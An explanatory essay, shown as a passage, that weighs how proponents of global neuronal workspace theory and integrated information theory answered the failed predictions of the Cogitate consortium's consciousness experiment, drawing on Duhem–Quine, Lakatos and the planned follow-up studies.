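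Dehaene offers two explanations, the first of which concerns how PFC stores information. In visual areas, neurons with similar preferences tend to cluster, so a large electrode picks up their shared preference. In PFC, he writes, neurons with different preferences are mixed, and the content lies in the pattern across millions of them. An electrode that pools tens of thousands of these neurons would average out most of that pattern. He therefore gives the positive results from PFC more weight than the null ones.

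This is a serious point about measurement, but it doesn't explain why Dehaene had expected the methods to work. In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues write that GNWT predicts both category and orientation will be decodable from PFC 0.3–0.5 seconds after onset, using the same three kinds of recording. The recordings did pick up category, so the mixing would have to hide orientation and identity more than it hides category. That could be true, since two views of a face differ less than a face and an object do. But Dehaene did not qualify the prediction this way beforehand.

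His second explanation is that participants may never have been aware of orientation, because it was always irrelevant. This would remove the problem, since GNWT does not predict that PFC broadcasts unconscious information. But it conflicts with the protocol, which describes orientation as "clearly seen" despite being irrelevant. The protocol also makes the offset prediction conditional on conscious detection, but puts no such condition on the orientation prediction. The explanation fits identity less well, because participants had to check the identity of relevant images to find their targets.

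Ferrante and colleagues maintain that people clearly experienced both features. They ask whether PFC broadcasts all conscious content, as GNWT says, or only some of it, such as categories and abstract concepts. If it broadcasts only some, a person could be conscious of which way a face is pointing without PFC carrying that information, and GNWT's proponents would have to redefine the role of PFC. In his lecture, Dehaene keeps to the stronger claim that every conscious content should have its own assembly of PFC neurons, even when a person or animal is only watching.

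### Evidence from single neurons

To support the idea that PFC contains finer codes than the consortium could detect, Dehaene relies on recordings from individual neurons in monkeys. The lecture describes several:

- In a 2012 study by Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, an image shown to one eye suppressed awareness of an image in the other. PFC neurons responded to the image the monkey perceived, although it did not have to report anything.
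- Kapoor and colleagues (2022) showed monkeys motion that could appear to go up or down, and used their eye movements to infer which they saw. Neurons preferring each direction switched on and off with perception.
- Bellet and colleagues (2022) decoded which of 10–15 pictures a monkey was viewing from groups of PFC neurons, even when five pictures appeared within half a second.
- A 2024 study by Bellet and colleagues found that PFC neurons encoded the identity of pictures in a sequence, their position in it and unexpected changes to the pattern.

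These findings make Dehaene's first explanation credible for identity, because PFC neurons distinguished individual pictures. The support for orientation is less direct, since neurons that distinguish upward from downward motion may not distinguish a face in profile from the same face from the front. Ferrante and colleagues also note that consciousness is hard to measure in animals and that overtraining can affect the results.

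Finding that PFC encodes some content also does not show that PFC makes that content conscious. In Dehaene's summary of the monkey studies, perception modulated 60–90% of neurons in lateral PFC and about 90% in high-level visual areas of the temporal lobe. He still argues that PFC is one of the strongest correlates of consciousness, because a later study found that face cells in the temporal lobe also respond to faces the monkey does not perceive.

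The lecture also includes some causal evidence. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) tested 15 patients with damage to the left PFC on digits masked to make them hard to see. The patients needed better viewing conditions than healthy people, and reported seeing less even when they named the digits equally well. This suggests that PFC contributes to conscious perception. But the patients could still see, and the damage was only on one side, so the study does not settle whether PFC is necessary for consciousness.

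### The missing comparison with unconscious processing

GNWT is mainly a theory of the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The preprint *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* argues that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions, because every image was clearly visible. Its abstract says that the results still validated several other predictions, including a brief ignition after an image appeared, regardless of how long the image lasted or whether it was relevant to the task.

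Some of these successes are less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives the predicted window for ignition as 0.2–0.8 seconds, but the agreed window for the onset response was 0.3–0.5 seconds. It also quotes the Nature article to list "sustained responses" among the findings that support GNWT, but omits the words that place those responses in occipital and lateral temporal cortex, where IIT had predicted them. It does not mention the missing response at offset.

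The central objection is sound, but it does not make the failures irrelevant. Researchers must compare seen and unseen images to show that ignition occurs *only* with consciousness, but they don't need that comparison to test whether ignition occurs *whenever* the content of consciousness changes. For that, they need a case where the content did change, and an absence of ignition then counts against the theory. Stimulus offset is such a case if people were conscious of the image disappearing.

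The objection also limits what GNWT's proponents can conclude from the onset response. Dehaene writes that without unseen images it is "impossible to decide" which activations reflected conscious processing. That applies to the burst in PFC as much as to the sustained activity in visual areas. The burst occurred when GNWT predicted conscious access, but the experiment can't show that it would have been absent if people had failed to see the images.

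## When a failed prediction counts against a theory

Boly, Koch and Tononi attribute the missing synchrony mainly to sparse electrodes, and Dehaene attributes the missing offset response to participants' attention. Both explanations keep the theory and reject another assumption behind the prediction. The proponents can do this without contradiction, because a theory of consciousness predicts what an electrode will record only when combined with other assumptions. Whether it is reasonable depends on how well supported the rejected assumption was beforehand and whether the new explanation can be tested.

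### How a failure divides the blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that experimenters never test a hypothesis in isolation, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge in general. A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims is false, but the failure doesn't show which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

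A failure can still make a theory less probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory has a probability of 0.5 and that an independent auxiliary assumption has a probability of 0.8. If both are true, the prediction fails with probability 0.05. Otherwise it fails with probability 0.7. The chance of failure is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18 if the theory is true and 0.7 if it is false. Since the theory started at 0.5, failure lowers it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.7), or about 0.20. A shakier auxiliary assumption protects the theory better:

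| Invented example | Auxiliary starts at 0.8 | Auxiliary starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory after a failed prediction | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Auxiliary after a failed prediction | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Theory after a successful prediction | 0.73 | 0.65 |

A shaky auxiliary assumption protects a theory when a prediction fails, but it also reduces the support the theory gains when the prediction succeeds. Proponents who endorse a prediction as critical are in effect treating its auxiliary assumptions as fairly secure, and they can't claim both the stronger support from a success and the weaker evidence against the theory from a failure.

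A theory's proponents can still become less confident in an assumption for reasons independent of the result. IIT's proponents have one such reason in the shortage of patients. The consortium had aimed to recruit 50 patients with electrodes, but Ferrante and colleagues report that the pandemic limited it to 34. This shortfall only partly explains why there were so few electrodes in V1/V2, since 50 patients would have supplied about 18 at the same rate, instead of 12.

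The failed prediction is not an independent reason to doubt the auxiliary assumption. In the example, the failure has already lowered that assumption's probability from 0.8 to 0.68, so a theorist who then restarts the calculation at 0.4 counts the failure twice. The suggestion that synchrony occurs at lower frequencies comes close to such double counting, because it rests largely on the data that contradicted the original prediction.

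### Lakatos and the consortium's position

Lakatos, whose approach the consortium adopted, proposed judging a research programme by how it develops over time. In his account, a programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only accommodate results already known.

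Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. The two proposals looked equally reasonable until astronomers searched for the planets.

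In their supplement, Ferrante and colleagues write that a theory can survive a failed prediction by refining its details, but that the scientific community can deem it degenerate if failures continue. Lakatos thought that even the best research programmes always face unexplained results, and he instead judged them by whether they kept producing successful new predictions. The consortium's emphasis on failures is closer to Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its conjectures. By Lakatos's criterion, one study can't show that either theory is degenerating, because nobody has yet tested most of the adjustments that the proponents made in response.

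The consortium gives little weight to the predictions that succeeded, because other theories make them too. According to Ferrante and colleagues, many theories share IIT's prediction about posterior cortex. One is recurrent processing theory, which holds that feedback among visual areas is enough for conscious vision. Some also share IIT's prediction about timing. GNWT's prediction about content in PFC overlaps with those of some higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state. In the invented example, if success had been 80% likely even with the theory false, it would have raised the theory's probability only from 0.50 to 0.51.

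The predictions that failed were more specific to each theory than the ones that did best. Ferrante and colleagues describe synchrony with V1/V2 as the more distinctive of IIT's predictions, and timing and connectivity as the more distinctive of GNWT's. The exception is the exploratory connectivity result, which favoured GNWT.

According to Ferrante and colleagues, revising a theory to accommodate its failed predictions usually creates a new problem, because the proponents would have to change features that the theory's framework motivated. If IIT's proponents stop expecting synchrony, they need another measurable sign of causal relations. If GNWT's proponents decide that PFC broadcasts only categories, they need another account of how people become conscious of a face's orientation.

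*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the failed predictions reveal more about the field's measurements than about its theories. This is a better defence for IIT than for GNWT, since the paper acknowledges that poor sensitivity can't explain the absence of the offset response that GNWT predicted.

No agreed method exists for combining a central prediction that failed weakly with a peripheral one that succeeded strongly. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal framework that accounts for how central each prediction is, how large the measurement error is and how consistent the results are across samples. They cite a "measure centrality index" that Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff proposed in 2024 to rate how important an empirical measure is to a theory. Such ratings would be most useful if both sides fixed them before seeing the data.

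### Whether the experiment tested integrated information theory

Melloni and colleagues had already used the "auxiliary" label in their protocol, so IIT's proponents did not invent it to escape the results. But the protocol applied the label only to the claim about location. Melloni and colleagues derived the persistence of the substrate from IIT's central claim about cause-effect structures, and treated synchrony as a sign of the relations within those structures. Their chart of predictions for both theories is captioned "Core predictions". So calling everything the experiment tested auxiliary would go further than the protocol did.

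Dehaene makes a related criticism in his statement in the supplement. He argues that the two theories' predictions differed greatly in how specific they were, because the experiment tested none of IIT's "massive mathematical backbone", including phi. In his view, any physiologist who knows how visual areas work would have predicted that they stay active for as long as a stimulus is present.

He is right about the mathematics, but his point about physiology is weaker. Boly, Koch and Tononi note that they predicted sustained activity despite widespread evidence that neurons adapt to a constant stimulus or respond mainly when it appears and disappears. The results agree with that evidence, since most face-selective electrodes responded only when the stimulus appeared. A physiologist might have expected some sustained activity, but not necessarily in category-selective areas.

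Dehaene's criticism also concerns only IIT's successes. The prediction that failed was lasting gamma synchrony between face-selective areas and V1/V2, which nobody regarded as common knowledge. If the experiment did not test IIT's mathematical core, the failure is not evidence against that core, so the criticism reduces both the credit IIT gets for its successes and the damage from its failure.

### The pseudoscience dispute

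After the consortium released its results in 2023, a large group of researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested "hand-picked auxiliary components" instead of the theory as a whole. They continued their case in a 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*.

Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that IIT explains subjective experience in objective, testable terms. They also argued that the attacks expose a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation. Even if they are right about the critics' assumptions, they still need to name results that would count against IIT's core to show that the theory is testable.

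Boly has named several. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, describe a 2022 debate in which the organisers asked theorists what would change their minds. They wrote it up after the Cogitate results were public, so it is only weak evidence of what the theorists would have said beforehand. According to this account, the following would seriously challenge IIT:

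- Approximations of phi turn out to be higher during generalised seizures, when people lose consciousness although brain activity increases.
- Phi turns out to be higher for molecules than for neurons or small columns of neurons, or higher over microseconds than over the time scale of experience.
- The feeling that space is extended turns out not to depend on grid-like networks in the cortex.

The paper also lists a more unusual commitment of IIT, that neurons can contribute to an experience while silent, provided they could have fired. Evidence that inactive neurons in the substrate contribute nothing would therefore count against the theory. Few other theories would make this prediction, so testing it would be much more distinctive than testing whether visual areas respond to pictures.

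These commitments count against the charge that IIT rules nothing out. Some of them are hard to test, though, because nobody can calculate phi exactly for a whole brain. Boly replied in the debate that researchers can calculate it exactly for small systems and approximate it for larger ones. She also cited the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Mudrik and colleagues answer that the index also fits other theories, including GNWT, and that IIT's proponents had not yet presented approximations for large-scale networks.

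The open letter's objection therefore identifies a real gap between IIT's core claims and what researchers can measure, but it doesn't establish that the theory is pseudoscience. If the tested predictions were only auxiliary, the experiment could not settle whether IIT is true. The complaint that the predictions were hand-picked also leaves out that the neutral researchers and the rival theorists helped choose them.

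### Whether the same objection applies to global neuronal workspace theory

GNWT also has a core that the experiment did not test directly. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on an AI model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) treat two properties as essential. The first is global availability, a system's ability to select a piece of information and use it flexibly in many tasks. The second is self-monitoring, its ability to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. They describe specialised neurons with long-distance connections as an implementation detail, largely irrelevant to whether machines could be conscious.

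The consortium did not test self-monitoring or whether the content it found in PFC was available to many different processes. A GNWT proponent could therefore use the defence that the critics attribute to IIT and say that the experiment tested only one proposed implementation of the workspace.

This defence works less well for GNWT because the theory's core is easier to connect to brain recordings. If a network makes information available to the rest of the brain, activity somewhere in that network should carry the information, and researchers can look for that activity. Phi, by contrast, depends partly on states that a network never enters during an experiment.

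Dehaene has also kept some of the riskier biological claims. In the account of the 2022 debate, he calls it a common error to equate GNWT with claims about prefrontal areas, because the workspace is spread across the brain. That would make it easier to drop the claims about PFC, but he still holds that PFC represents every conscious content, and adds that it should do so in as much detail as the person experiences. As long as he holds this, a sufficiently sensitive recording that finds no trace in PFC of an orientation the person clearly experienced would count against a central biological claim.

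Dehaene said that evidence outside the Cogitate predictions could also substantially challenge GNWT, if it showed that people can have two separate, competing conscious experiences at once. He also said that no current theory of consciousness is precise enough to be called a theory, and suggested "framework" or "hypothesis" instead, even for GNWT. Mudrik and colleagues agree that none of the theories fully specifies how its central claims translate into biology. For GNWT, they ask how many neurons and areas must take part, and how closely and for how long they must synchronise. Until proponents answer such questions, they have considerable freedom to reinterpret a failed prediction.

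### Three questions for each explanation

A defence of a theory after a failed prediction is more credible if the proponents had not treated the prediction as critical, if they had stated the exception beforehand, and if the explanation leads to a new test that it could fail. The two main explanations compare as follows:

| Question | IIT: too few electrodes to detect synchrony | GNWT: people did not notice the offset |
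|---|---|---|
| Had the proponents endorsed the prediction as critical? | Yes | Yes |
| Had they stated the exception beforehand? | Only as a general warning about the limits of the methods | Partly, since the protocol required people to detect the offset but also assumed that they saw each image throughout |
| Does the explanation yield a new test? | Yes, with denser recording in V1/V2 | Yes, by measuring whether people notice the offset |

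The first answer counts equally against both camps. The second counts less against Dehaene because part of his explanation was published before the results, although the final criterion did not allow for it. Melloni and colleagues could record such allowances in their chart of possible outcomes, which used a separate colour for failures that would be less conclusive because they might reflect the limits of the methods.

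On the third question, the IIT proponents' explanation that coverage was too sparse can be tested by checking the original prediction again with denser recordings. If these still show no sustained synchrony, sparse coverage can no longer explain its absence. This test works only if the proponents specify the frequency and duration of the synchrony in advance, because a prediction that leaves them open would be very hard to refute.

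Dehaene's explanation leads to the new prediction that PFC should ignite when people notice an image disappearing but not when they miss it, even if the image and its timing are identical. Confirming this would be progress in Lakatos's sense, provided the experiment measured noticing independently of PFC activity.

Dehaene proposes two experiments. The first would make the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object move behind a screen. PFC might then respond because the event attracts attention or matters more, so a positive result would not show that the response reflects consciousness. The second would use "quantified introspection", in which people report their experience in a measurable way, to find out how long they stay aware of an image. This addresses the disputed assumption more directly, although asking people to monitor their experience could change how long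 it lasts.

His explanation for the missing orientation information can also be tested. If he is right, recordings from many single neurons in PFC should reveal orientation where large electrodes did not.

### The follow-up experiments

The consortium designed a second experiment alongside the first to compare images that people see with images they miss. According to the protocol, participants play a demanding video game while faces and objects appear in the background for half a second, fading over the last quarter of a second. Every 9 to 18 seconds, the game pauses, an arrow points to a location, and participants say whether they had just seen something there. They later watch a replay of the same display, ignoring the game and looking for the faces or objects.

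This supplies the comparison that GNWT's proponents said was missing. They predict that PFC activity will reveal the category and location of an image about 0.3–0.5 seconds after it appears, but only if the person sees it. They also predict more PFC activity just before an image that the person misses, because the workspace would already be occupied. IIT's proponents predict that people will be more likely to see an image if category-selective areas are more excitable beforehand, or more synchronised with V1/V2.

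The second experiment can't resolve every dispute from the first. It doesn't vary how long images last, so it won't show whether noticing an offset produces ignition. It tests location but not orientation. It also retests IIT's prediction about synchrony with V1/V2, but surgeons again choose where the intracranial electrodes go, so coverage may still be too sparse. As of September 2026, the Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* page listed the datasets from the first experiment but no results from the second.

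Animal experiments could address both the electrode problem and the question of causation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who has long worked with Dehaene on GNWT. Ferrante and colleagues say the project includes both recordings with fine probes and direct interventions in brain activity. These could test Dehaene's claim about mixed neurons and IIT's claim that posterior cortex can support experience without PFC. Boly, Koch and Tononi also suggest showing slowly changing images to find out what triggers the brief PFC responses.

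A separate project comes closer to testing IIT's account of what experience is like. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) plan to compare IIT with predictive processing, which treats perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The blind spot is the part of the visual field where the eye has no light receptors. Tononi and Boly are among the authors, along with Karl Friston and Jakob Hohwy, leading advocates of predictive processing. IIT's proponents use the cause-effect structure of grid-like networks to explain why space feels extended. A failed prediction here would therefore bear on a claim they derived from the theory's account of experience, although getting from that claim to a measurement will still require auxiliary assumptions.
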